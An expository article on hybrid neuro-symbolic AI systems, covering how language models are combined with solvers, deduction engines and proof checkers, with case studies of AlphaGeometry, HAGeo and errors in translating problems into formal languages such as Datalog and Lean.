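# Hybrid AI systems that combine neural models, hand-written rules and formal methods, and why they are hard to move between domains

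## What hybrid AI systems are made of

A hybrid AI system is a program in which neural networks, hand-written rules and formal tools, such as equation solvers or proof checkers, pass results to one another. Researchers often call the field neuro-symbolic AI, where "neuro" refers to the networks and "symbolic" to the logic and explicit rules. Such systems prove theorems, plan routes, review contracts and play Go.

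A simple hybrid system can solve a schoolbook puzzle in which a farmer's chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and the question is how many of each there are. A language model (a neural network that produces text) turns the puzzle into constraints: c and r are non-negative whole numbers, with c + r = 35 and 2c + 4r = 94. A constraint solver, which searches systematically for values that meet every condition, returns 23 chickens and 12 rabbits. A few lines of ordinary code connect the two programs and apply one hand-written rule. If the solver finds no solution, the code sends the puzzle back to the language model, at most three times. Otherwise, it prints the answer.

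If the language model writes 49 where the puzzle has 94, no whole numbers fit, because chickens and rabbits all have an even number of legs. The solver correctly reports that no solution exists, and the rule triggers a second attempt, which probably comes out right. If the language model instead swaps the leg counts and writes 4c + 2r = 94, the solver correctly solves the equations it was given and returns 12 chickens and 23 rabbits. Every constraint holds, so the rule prints this wrong answer.

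*Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a tutorial from the Vienna University of Technology, describes a real session in which a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. The language model writes the problem in MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems, specifying that the tour must have nine different stops, start in Vienna and minimize total distance. The solver returns a tour of 1564 km and marks it as optimal, and the language model lists the towns in a sentence. The surrounding code checks the grammar and types of each constraint before accepting it and adding the next. If it finds an error, it returns the line and column so that the language model can try again. This check stops malformed constraints, but it would miss a distance miscopied from the table, and the solver would then prove a tour optimal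 for the wrong distances.

### Three kinds of component

Neural networks learn from examples, so they can handle input that nobody could describe by rule, such as a photograph or a puzzle in somebody's own words. Dhayalkar, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, describes them as scalable and robust, but weak at handling new combinations of familiar parts and short on formal guarantees. The lack of guarantees is a separate problem from the error rate, because even a network that is right 99 times in 100 gives its wrong answer in the same fluent form as the rest.

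The error rate can also rise with the amount of work. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, a language model conducted synthetic intake interviews with all the rules in its prompt. With up to 48 questions, it decided at least 58 of 60 interviews correctly, which was not measurably worse than a hybrid with a rule engine. It decided only 39 of 60 correctly at 64 questions and 31 at 96, while the hybrid was correct in all 770 of its runs. Because the interviews were synthetic and most of the catalogue's measurements come from one family of models, the hybrid's advantage may well begin at a different length for other models.

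Heuristics are hand-written rules that usually help but carry no guarantee. The limit of three retries in the farm puzzle is one. They take almost no computation and anybody can read them, but they are local, each suited to the setting it was written for. Handschuh and colleagues encountered this problem with a rule about quotations. Their system accepted a value from a document only if the language model also supplied a quotation that the code could find word for word in the text. This is a sensible defence against invented values, but with a small open model of 8 billion parameters, the hybrid extracted 45 per cent of values correctly and the model alone 60 per cent, because the rule rejected correct values. They also repeat a caution from earlier work on safeguards that a rule around a model covers only the failures foreseen by the people who wrote it.

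A formal component derives its output from its input by exact rules. Examples include SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and proof checkers such as Lean, which verify a mathematical proof step by step. People want these components to be sound, meaning that they never accept a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. Stating a problem formally is often a greater obstacle than its size, since modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, as Szeider points out. Almost no one can write the constraints that define a "fair" timetable, even though almost anyone can describe one. The choice of constraints also affects how fast the solver runs. If the constraints overlook a symmetry, the solver works through millions of equivalent arrangements, and adding one constraint can cut the time from days to seconds.

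Even an exact component's guarantee covers only the formal statement it receives. The 12 chickens example shows that a system can provably satisfy its specification and still not do what the user wanted, a point that Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. Guarantees on single components also do not always extend to the complete system, and Marra and colleagues list establishing when they do as an open research problem. An abstract in the programme of ICFP/SPLASH (2025), a joint conference on programming languages, describes the current way of building reasoning tools that include language models as ad hoc and says it lacks the strong guarantees of traditional symbolic algorithms.

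### Ways of connecting them

An interface is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. Hybrid systems differ mostly in what passes through their interfaces and which component controls when it does.

The easiest arrangement to trust is one where a model proposes answers and a checker verifies them, because bad guesses then only waste time. Handschuh and colleagues say that correctness comes from the checker, while the chance of finding an answer depends on the model. They give the example of LLM-Modulo, a planning framework from 2024. A language model alone produced executable plans in about 12 per cent of cases, and in one domain the figure rose to 82 per cent once a sound validator returned the errors it found. Language models have improved a great deal since, but the arrangement works the same way. AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, also combines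 a learned proposer with an exact deduction engine.

The checker in a hybrid system may test for speed rather than truth. In a method that Szeider describes, a language model proposes streamliners, which are extra constraints that shrink a solver's search. Code tries each proposal on about fifteen easy instances, discards those that cause errors or slow the solver down, and keeps the best three after about ten minutes. On the Social Golfers problem, a scheduling puzzle in which no two golfers may share a group twice, one streamliner let the solver finish in three minutes on instances that had gone unsolved for ten hours. A streamliner may rule out valid solutions, so the method also runs the solver on the original problem at the same time.

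The model's mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed when it translates a problem into a formal language and a solver does the reasoning, as with the farm puzzle. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) names Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, as early systems of this type; each turns questions into logical formulas. LLM+P does the same for planning problems, and PAL has the model write a Python program instead of a formula. In the basic version, no later component compares the formal text with the original words, so a mistranslation that parses goes undetected. Whether a solver helps depends on the model and the problem. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that solvers helped weaker models such as CodeLlama-13B, and helped with hard logic puzzles that require trial and error. On shallow word problems like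 the farm puzzle, language models already did well without a solver.

In a third family of systems, a neural network interprets the raw input and rules reason over its output. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (2019) uses a neural network to extract features from pictures and a symbolic module to answer questions about the scene from those features. Similarly, a language model can read a contract and extract the customer's name with a supporting quotation, and rules then determine whether to accept it as a fact. The two parts are connected by concepts, which are intermediate symbols such as "customer" or "pedestrian". A network can attach the wrong meaning to a concept and still produce correct final answers in training, a fault known as a reasoning shortcut.

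Control code can also wrap a model and govern what it does at each step. When the model is a language model, engineers call this code a harness. It builds the prompts, calls the tools, keeps the state and checks the results. How much the code controls varies widely. In one design from Handschuh and colleagues, rules choose the next interview question based on the answers so far, and the language model only phrases the question or interprets the reply. In the Austrian tour planner, the language model decides when to call the solver. Most published systems also leave such decisions to the model. Handschuh and colleagues put the rules in charge in all thirteen of their patterns for accountability, because every call to the model then leaves a dated record that an auditor can replay.

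A router picks a component for each case. Rules might settle the applications they can decide outright and pass the rest to a language model or a person. This helps only if the components fail on different cases. Handschuh and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which a solver-backed method and a language model reasoning step by step in prose failed on different cases. They advise against routing by the model's own confidence and prefer to use an "unknown" result from the rules as the signal. Working systems nest several of these arrangements. One telephone triage service in the catalogue combines five of the patterns listed there.

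Much of the literature sorts hybrid AI systems with a taxonomy that the American computer scientist Henry Kautz presented in a 2020 lecture and published in 2022. In its notation, brackets mark a component that sits inside another. Symbolic[Neuro] is a symbolic program that calls a network as a subroutine, as in AlphaGo, whose tree search uses networks trained to evaluate Go positions. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) uses the same label for a legal AI system that assesses online hate speech. In Neuro|Symbolic, a network passes its output to a symbolic stage. The other four types are networks that take in and put out symbols, as in machine translation; networks with rules compiled into their training; networks whose predictions must fit a fixed schema; and networks with explicit reasoning steps in their architecture, written Neuro[Symbolic].

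Usage of Kautz's labels has since drifted. Handschuh and colleagues file language models that call tools under Neuro[Symbolic]. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026, reserve that label for reasoning inside the network and put tool use in a separate category outside Kautz's scheme. They count a system as neurosymbolic only if symbols with defined operations take a direct part in training or inference. By that test, a language model that writes a query for a reasoning engine to execute qualifies, but one that looks things up in a database does not. The looser term "hybrid system" covers both.

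### From expert systems to language models

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s consisted of hand-written rules. MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections, represented uncertainty with certainty factors that its builders attached to the rules. These systems coped badly with noisy input, and specialists had to spell out everything they knew, a problem engineers called the knowledge-engineering bottleneck. Neural networks came back into favour in the late 1980s, and researchers soon tried to combine them with rules. KBANN, in 1994, inserted logical rules into a network and extracted rules from it again, and a regular workshop series on the combination began in 2005. Deep learning then became the main approach to perception, and researchers built new hybrids around it, including AlphaGo in 2016 and DeepProbLog in 2018, a logic programming language whose basic facts can come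 from a network. Language models made hybrids easier to build because they could draft the formal input that had previously required an expert. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this history. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus advocate hybrids and argue against the view that larger networks will suffice. Marra and colleagues, who also work in the field, observe that symbolic tools are already central to the strongest language models, both as aids in use and as a source of training signal.

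### What changes when a system moves

A domain is a subject area with its own facts, rules and vocabulary. For example, "consideration" has a different meaning in contract law than in everyday speech. A modality is a kind of data, so a photograph and a laser scan of the same street are different modalities. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. It can happen within a single domain, for instance when a program that learned to add handwritten two-digit numbers receives ten-digit ones. Hybrids sometimes handle such a shift better than neural networks do. Marra and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on adding digit sequences, in which training the neural and symbolic parts together beat purely neural baselines on longer sequences.

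Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right: of 100 predictions made with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

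ECE = sum over groups of (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90 per cent and gets 45 right, which is 75 per cent. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60 per cent and gets 24 right, which is also 60 per cent. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where 0 is perfect calibration. This value applies only to the data used to measure it. After a distribution shift, accuracy may fall while the network's confidence stays the same.

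Suppose the farm-puzzle program is given a contract and asked whether all its clauses can be met at once. The solver runs as before, since nothing in it refers to animals. The language model can probably still read the text, though nobody has measured how often it translates a clause correctly. The retry rule, which was harmless for farm puzzles, becomes a fault because a contract may really contradict itself. In that case "no solution" is the right answer, and three more attempts can only add chances of getting a wrong one. Anyone reusing a hybrid system has to find out which parts carry over and which need rebuilding.

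## A learned proposer with an exact checker in olympiad geometry

AlphaGeometry is a hybrid system from Google DeepMind that proves theorems in plane geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, reported that it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. This is about as many as an average gold medallist solves. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that systems from Google and OpenAI have since reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. AlphaGeometry is still worth studying because other researchers have rebuilt its engine, extended its language and replaced its neural network with hand-written rules, and their results help to show how much each layer contributes.

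### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry takes problems written in a small formal language about points. One example is the theorem that a triangle's three altitudes, the lines from each corner perpendicular to the opposite side, meet at one point. The formal version defines a triangle ABC and a point D such that BD is perpendicular to AC and CD is perpendicular to AB, so two altitudes cross at D. The goal, written `perp a d b c`, is to prove that AD is perpendicular to BC, which means the third altitude also passes through D.

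This language has no names for lines or circles, and it represents a line as a pair of points. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which describes the successor system, lists nine relations that the original language can express. They include equal lengths, equal angles, parallel lines and four points on one circle. At most two conditions define each new point, so a program can compute coordinates for all the points and draw the figure.

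A deductive database then derives new facts from the known ones, using rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". One such rule might be that two lines perpendicular to a third are parallel. The program applies every rule wherever the points satisfy its conditions, adds the conclusions to the known facts and repeats, until it derives the goal or a pass yields nothing new.

Rules of this kind are clumsy for long chains of sums over angles and lengths, so AlphaGeometry also has an algebraic component. It describes each line by its angle to the horizontal, s(AB) for the line AB. The statement ∠ABC = ∠XYZ then becomes s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ). Logarithms do the same for ratios, because AB:CD = EF:GH means that log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Every fact now has the form a − b = c − d, and the program can write the facts as rows of a matrix and solve them by Gaussian elimination,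 the schoolbook method of adding equations to remove variables. Trinh and colleagues give an example with three known facts:

a − b = b − c
d − c = a − d
b − c = c − e

With the columns in the order a, b, c, d, e, the rows are (1, −2, 1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, −1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, −2, 0, 1). Adding the first two rows gives −2b + 2d = 0, so b = d, which is not one of the three original facts. Full elimination also gives a = 1.5d − 0.5e and c = 0.5d + 0.5e. The program returns every new equality to the database, where it may trigger further rules. When the database finds that two lines are parallel, the program adds a row to the matrix that equates their directions. The two components, which together form the deduction engine, alternate until neither adds anything, usually within seconds.

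The engine cannot create a point. Many olympiad proofs need one that the problem never mentions, called an auxiliary point, and there is no limit to the points one could add. AlphaGeometry leaves this choice to a language model. In a sample run of the published code, the engine stalls on the altitude problem with only A, B, C and D to work with. The language model offers two constructions, and its higher-scoring one is a point E where the lines AC and BD cross. The engine then completes the proof in a fraction of a second:

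1. BD is perpendicular to AC, so the angles AEB and DEC are both right angles.
2. AB is perpendicular to CD, and AE is perpendicular to DE. The angle between AB and AE therefore equals the angle between CD and DE, so ∠BAE = ∠CDE.
3. Triangles EAB and EDC have two equal angles, so they are similar, and EB:EC = EA:ED.
4. Triangles EBC and EAD both have a right angle at E, and by step 3 the sides around it are in the same ratio. They are similar too, so ∠EBC = ∠EAD.
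5. AD therefore makes the same angle with AE as BC makes with BE. Since AE is perpendicular to BE, AD is perpendicular to BC.

Every triangle in steps 3 and 4 has a corner at E, so the solver could not apply the rule for similar triangles until the language model added that point. A useless point would only have made the search take longer.

The language model is small, with 151 million parameters, and was trained without human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and ran the engine on them. For each fact the engine derived, a traceback program found the smallest set of conditions that the proof needed. When the proof used a point that was not needed to construct the objects in the fact, the team moved that point from the problem statement into the proof, making it an example of a helpful auxiliary point. After 72 hours on 100,000 processors,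 they had 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used auxiliary points. They trained the model on the full set, then trained it further on the 9 million.

To solve a problem, the system alternates between the model and the engine. The search keeps the 512 most promising partial constructions at a time and adds up to 16 points to each, and 10,000 processors run the engine.

### Which layer does the work

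Trinh and colleagues measured how much each part contributed by adding the parts one at a time. On the 30 olympiad problems, a test now usually called IMO-30, the deductive database alone solved 7 and the full engine solved 14. With hand-written heuristics for adding points, the engine solved 18. With the trained language model instead, it solved 25, so by this count the model accounts for 11 of the 25 solutions. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs by itself, and only 15 when it proposed points to the engine.

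The language model's advantage over heuristics was smaller on a second test of 231 problems, which includes textbook exercises and famous theorems. The engine solved 92.2 per cent of them with heuristics and 98.7 per cent with the language model, a gain of 6.5 points, compared with about 23 on IMO-30. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) cite this result in *Newclid*, a rewrite of AlphaGeometry's engine. They concluded that the engine mattered more and concentrated on improving it. But the engine alone solves 198 of the 231 problems, which leaves a proposer little room to add to the total. Replacing the heuristics with the language model cut the number of unsolved problems from 18 to 3.

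Wu's method, a purely algebraic technique from the 1970s, was also stronger than it first appeared. It turns a problem's conditions into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points and tests whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues credited it with 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) and solved 15, although they could not express four of the problems in their tool's format. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each, and ran out of memory within five minutes on the problems it failed to solve.

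Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine fail on different problems, so running both and taking whichever finishes first solved 21 problems without a neural network. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the complete AlphaGeometry had missed, bringing their combined total to 27. Trinh and colleagues preferred step-by-step deduction partly because Wu's method does not produce a proof that a person can follow.

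A more direct test of the language model is to remove it. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2026) present HAGeo, a system that runs on ordinary processors and chooses its auxiliary points by rule. It first computes coordinates for the figure and looks for points with a property that their definition does not guarantee. For instance, the midpoint of two existing points always lies on the line between them, but if it also falls on a circle already in the figure, HAGeo lists it as a candidate. It also lists points where three or more lines or circles cross, reflections and feet of perpendiculars that land on another line, and a few random constructions. Each attempt adds points in up to six rounds, picking at random from the current candidates in each round, and then runs the engine.

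On IMO-30, the test that made AlphaGeometry famous, HAGeo's engine alone solved 15 problems, and HAGeo with its heuristics solved 28. Duan and colleagues put AlphaGeometry, whose model was trained on 100 million theorems, at 24, having rejected one of its 25 published proofs. They also tried adding points at random, which solved 24 as well. (An earlier version of the study, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), gave 25.)

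The 30-problem set is small, and Duan and colleagues judged most of its problems fairly easy. They assembled a harder set, HAGeo-409, of 409 problems that users of a Chinese olympiad platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The scores below for random points and HAGeo are pass@k results, which count a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Duan and colleagues chose 2,048 attempts to roughly match the number of engine runs they allowed AlphaGeometry.

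| Difficulty | Problems | HAGeo's engine alone | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 75 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 20 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 103 (25.2%) | 177 (43.3%) | 204 (49.9%) | 263 (64.3%) | 287 (70.2%) |

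The columns for the engine alone, random points and HAGeo use the same engine, so the differences between them measure the effect of the proposer. Adding random points roughly doubles the number of problems the engine solves, and choosing points by their geometric properties adds another 59 for the same number of attempts. The advantage of choosing points this way grows with difficulty. Between levels 1 and 3, HAGeo solves 141 problems to random points' 127, but between levels 4 and 5 it solves more than twice as many as random points.

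The AlphaGeometry column is harder to interpret, because AlphaGeometry differs from the other systems in more than its proposer. It ran with its own engine, which took 42.77 seconds per IMO-30 problem on average, compared with 1.75 for HAGeo's. Each engine run was limited to 60 seconds, which put the slower engine at a disadvantage. HAGeo's engine also accepts two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's does not. To fit a 64-core machine and a limit of an hour and a half, Duan and colleagues cut AlphaGeometry's search from 512 partial constructions to 16 and from 16 points deep to 8. This probably lowered its score, since Trinh and colleagues had found that keeping only 8 partial constructions lowered the IMO-30 score from 25 to 21. The IMO-30 comparison favours AlphaGeometry instead, because its score of 24 there comes from its published proofs, which were made with far more hardware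 than HAGeo used.

The study does not combine AlphaGeometry's language model with HAGeo's engine, an experiment that would separate the two effects. It shows that on problems of moderate difficulty, a fast engine with thousands of guesses that take little compute can match a slow engine with a small trained model. It provides little evidence about what a larger, newer model could contribute.

Chervonyi and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems of IMO-30, and 42 of the 50 in a wider set that covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. Its engine alone solved 15 and 16 respectively. The language models use the architecture of Google's Gemini and were trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove. The original AlphaGeometry's language model received only the problem and the points added so far.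 The new models also receive the facts the engine has already derived, the further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and those that hold numerically in the diagram.

Even here, the variety of guesses matters a great deal. When the language model gave only its most likely answer, with no search, AlphaGeometry2 solved 2 of the 26 problems that need auxiliary points. With 32 varied answers, it solved 9. One model solved 27 of the 50 problems after only 250 training steps (about 200 million tokens). The engine alone solves 16, and the fully trained system with a single search tree solves 38. A barely trained proposer with a large search therefore produced about half of the gain, which fits the HAGeo result. Full training produced the other half, but Chervonyi and colleagues did not test whether hand-written heuristics on the same engine could have done as well.

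IMO-30 is now too easy to settle the matter. HAGeo solves 28 of its problems, and so does AlphaGeometry2 with a single search tree. TongGeometry, another system with a learned proposer, solves 28 without the network that rates how promising each partial construction is, and all 30 with it. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), the paper on TongGeometry, also describes a deduction engine that solves nearly as many of a set of 225 olympiad problems as the full AlphaGeometry system, without adding any points. On harder problems, AlphaGeometry2 solved 20 of 30 that experts had nominated for the IMO but the contest never used, and HAGeo solved 2 of the 22 hardest in its own set. The two sets contain different problems, so these results can't be used to rank the systems.

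It is hard to separate the contributions of the two layers because the language model learned from the engine. Trinh and colleagues found that a model trained only on the proofs with auxiliary points solved 21 of the 30 problems. Training it first on all the proofs, most of which used only deduction, raised the score to 25. They infer that whether an auxiliary point is good depends on the engine that will use it. If so, part of what a proposer learned may no longer apply when it is paired with a stronger engine.

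### A wrong proof from an exact engine

The proof that Duan and colleagues rejected, AlphaGeometry's solution to problem 1 of the 2020 olympiad, has an error in its ninth step. Earlier steps establish that ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE. The ninth step concludes that ∠OPM = ∠ODE. That would follow if ∠ONM = ∠ONE, which requires M, N and E to lie on one line, but no earlier step proves that they do.

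The theorem is true, so nothing in the final answer looked wrong. AlphaGeometry also checks its steps numerically against the diagram, but that check cannot catch this kind of gap, because a true statement holds in the diagram even if the proof does not justify it. Duan and colleagues suspect a mistake in the implementation. They had an IMO gold medallist read HAGeo's proofs on IMO-30 before counting them.

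Sicca and colleagues had already found that the engine was difficult to audit. AlphaGeometry comes with two text files that are supposed to list its definitions and rules, but the program also applies rules that exist only in the code. In rare cases it takes a fact directly from a numerical check on the diagram. Their rewrite documents the hidden rules, fixes bugs and lets a person apply one theorem at a time to see its effect. AlphaGeometry2 addresses part of the problem by writing the facts it takes from the diagram into the proof, such as that two points are distinct or that two triangles have their corners in the same clockwise order.

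In AlphaGeometry, the same engine finds the deductions and checks them, so a bug in its code can lead to an invalid proof even though the rules of geometry are sound. That engine also generated the training data, so a bug could have put faulty proofs there too. Keeping a hybrid system's checker small and separate from its search leaves people with less code to trust.

### What is specific to geometry in each layer

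The problem language is the most obviously specialised part. Trinh and colleagues could express 75 per cent of the IMO geometry problems they considered, after setting aside combinatorial ones, and built IMO-30 from those. Chervonyi and colleagues report that the original language covered 66 per cent of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. They raised this to 88 per cent by adding moving points, sums of lengths and angles, and problems that require finding a value. The remaining problems involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or a variable number of points.

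Even within plane geometry, the original language had gaps. It could not state the length of a segment, so AlphaGeometry could not use the Pythagorean theorem. AlphaGeometry also could not find the third angle of a triangle given the other two. Sicca and colleagues compare this to overfitting, because the system handles olympiad problems far better than ordinary ones.

Google DeepMind's other olympiad system, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a general-purpose formal language. When the company developed AlphaProof, Lean's mathematical library lacked so many notions of school geometry, including circles inscribed in triangles, that many problems were impractical to state. As *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains, the team therefore gave the plane geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad to AlphaGeometry2 instead.

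Specialists write the rules and most extensions to them. To prove that the crossing point X of lines a and b lies on a circle, geometers often define a second point X′ where line a meets the circle. If they can show that X′ also lies on b, then X and X′ must be the same point, since two lines cross only once. The first AlphaGeometry could not reason this way because its engine did not allow two names for one location. Chervonyi and colleagues added the technique to AlphaGeometry2 by hand. According to *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the developers of InternGeometry, a more recent language-model agent, also had to add it to the older open-source engines, along with standard results such as Menelaus' theorem. Two of the IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2 fails to solve require techniques its engine still lacks,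 such as inversion. Chervonyi and colleagues also wrote several pages of rules for inequalities but left them out of the system.

Much of the engine's speed also comes from methods specific to geometry. In the worst case, the original search for similar triangles could grow with the eighth power of the number of points. AlphaGeometry2 instead computes a signature for each triangle's shape and looks for signatures that occur twice. This and a faster implementation cut the average time on 25 hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. A faster engine allows more guesses, and HAGeo shows how much that helps. However, the signature method can't be used in subjects without triangles.

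The numerical checks need a diagram with coordinates. The engine uses the coordinates to reject false candidates with little computation, and HAGeo uses them to find points with unexpected properties. Few other subjects have anything comparable; contract clauses, for example, have no coordinates. HAGeo's heuristics depend on these checks and on midpoints, reflections and perpendiculars, so they are useless outside geometry.

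The synthetic data also depends on geometry, though less obviously, because a random sequence of constructions nearly always gives a figure that can exist, and the engine can then deduce true facts about it. Trinh and colleagues name four things that another field would need before it could copy the method: an implementation of its objects and definitions, a generator of random starting conditions, a deduction engine, and a way to trace each conclusion back to the conditions it needs. They expect difficulty even within mathematics, since formal versions of combinatorics were at an early stage when they wrote and building a strong engine takes deep knowledge of its field. The alternation between proposer and engine carries over to a new field, but most of the work is in building these four components.

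Somebody also has to translate each problem into the formal language. Trinh and colleagues did this by hand. For HAGeo-409, Duan and colleagues tried to automate it by giving GPT-4o more than 2,000 problems and a few worked examples. Only about half could be written as a sequence of constructions, and the model, without help, converted fewer than 20 per cent into a version whose conclusion passed a numerical check. People then corrected the rest where the language allowed, which left just over 1,000 problems. HAGeo-409 consists mainly of those with a difficulty rating. The check would still accept a conversion that had turned the problem into a different true theorem, so the share the model translated faithfully could be lower than 20 per cent suggests.

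Chervonyi and colleagues had more success with olympiad problems alone. They had Gemini translate each problem five times and then combine the translations into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 IMO problems that their formal language can express, with almost no mistakes on the easier ones. A separate program found a valid diagram for 43 of the 44. At the 2025 olympiad, the combined system was given the geometry problem in ordinary language and solved it in 20 seconds.

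## Translating a problem into a formal language

AlphaGeometry's developers translated their olympiad problems into its formal language by hand. In many other hybrid systems, a language model does the translation, which is called autoformalisation, and a solver or proof checker then works out the answer. As the farm puzzle showed, a solver can correctly solve the wrong equations, so the answer is trustworthy only if the translation is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing as the original.

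### Language models that write for solvers

In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) credit Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, all from 2023, with establishing this pattern. LINC translates a question into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", and passes it to a theorem prover. Logic-LM can translate into several formal languages, each with its own solver. If the solver reports an error, Logic-LM returns the message to the model for another attempt.

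Older designs such as Logic-LM and LINC can fail badly on unfamiliar material. Li, Qiu and colleagues reran them with two models, Seed and DeepSeek, on ContractNLI, which asks whether a contract supports a given statement. Each model got about 80 per cent right when it reasoned step by step in prose. Logic-LM got nothing right with either model, and LINC got 16 per cent with Seed and 0.2 per cent with DeepSeek. The scoring treats a missing answer as wrong, so results this low probably reflect formal text that would not run. But on a set of medical calculations, Logic-LM beat the same models' prose reasoning by 6 to 9 points.

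Systems from 2026 put more hand-written checks between the model and the solver. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (Ramírez and Alvarez, 2026) describes one for puzzles about ordering items. Its language model, Qwen3-4B, is small enough to run on a laptop. The model's output can specify that one item comes before or after another, that an item has a fixed position, or that every item of one type comes before every item of another. For example, if "ingest" is a data task, "train" is a model task, and the puzzle puts all data tasks before all model tasks, the model writes `type_before(data, model)` and ordinary code derives `before(ingest, train)`.

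The model must also quote the words in the puzzle that support each constraint. The code rejects names that do not occur in the puzzle and looks for the quoted words in the text. If those words clearly give the opposite order from the constraint, the code swaps the two items. A solver then tries every possible order, which is practical because no puzzle has more than seven items.

On 120 logic puzzles, Qwen got 31.7 per cent right by answering directly. With a plain solver and no check on the quotations it got 27.5 per cent, and with the checks and repairs it got 93.3 per cent. The model and prompt were the same in both solver versions, so the gain came from what the code did with the model's output. In the plain version, 73 of the 120 translations ran normally, but 40 of those gave the wrong order.

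The repairs are heuristics for mistakes that small models often make, and they do not suit every model or task. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, another small model, often failed to write usable constraints for puzzles with types. Qwen did so well answering the same puzzles directly that the solver was not worth using.

### Wrong syntax and wrong meaning

A syntax error breaks the rules of the formal language, and the compiler or solver rejects it. A meaning error is well formed but describes a different problem. The difference is easy to see in Datalog, a language of simple rules from which an engine derives every fact it can. If `Flight` lists the direct flights between airports, this program finds every airport that a traveller can reach from another:

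```
Trip(A,B) :- Flight(A,B).
Trip(A,C) :- Trip(A,B), Flight(B,C).
```

If the model misspells `Trip` once, the compiler rejects the program because it uses an undeclared relation. If the model leaves out the second line, the program compiles and runs but finds only direct flights.

In *DatalogBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 136 tasks in plain English and ran the resulting programs on data that the models had not seen. Of the 9,792 programs, each written in a single attempt, 27.2 per cent failed to compile and 14.8 per cent compiled but computed the wrong facts.

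Two coding agents also revised their programs for up to four turns. After each turn, they saw either the compiler's error or the differences between their output and the correct output on one example. Codex, running GPT 5.6 Sol, cut compile failures from 35 of the 136 tasks to fewer than one on average, but cut other failures, mostly programs with the wrong meaning, only from about 29 to 23. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, cut compile failures from about 20 to fewer than one and other failures from 29 to 17. Testing on real data caught only some of the programs with the wrong meaning. In an average run, about 129 of the Codex programs matched their example exactly, but about 17 of those failed on new data.

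Mathematical statements have the same problem, and a proof checker can make it harder to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the extreme value theorem as an example: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. In the faithful Lean version, if K is compact and non-empty and f is continuous on K, then some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

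A second version drops the word "non-empty". The empty set is compact but contains no x, so this version is false. The English sentence also omits the word, because mathematicians take non-emptiness for granted, so a word-for-word translation produces the false version. A third version keeps the hypothesis but swaps the order of the quantifiers in the conclusion: for every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x). This holds for any function, continuous or not, because x can be y.

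Lean accepts all three versions as well formed. Trying to prove them would cast doubt on the version without "non-empty", which is false, so a sound checker will not accept a proof of it. The version with the swapped order has a one-line proof and would pass even though it is not the intended theorem, just as a numerical check on a geometry problem would accept a different true theorem.

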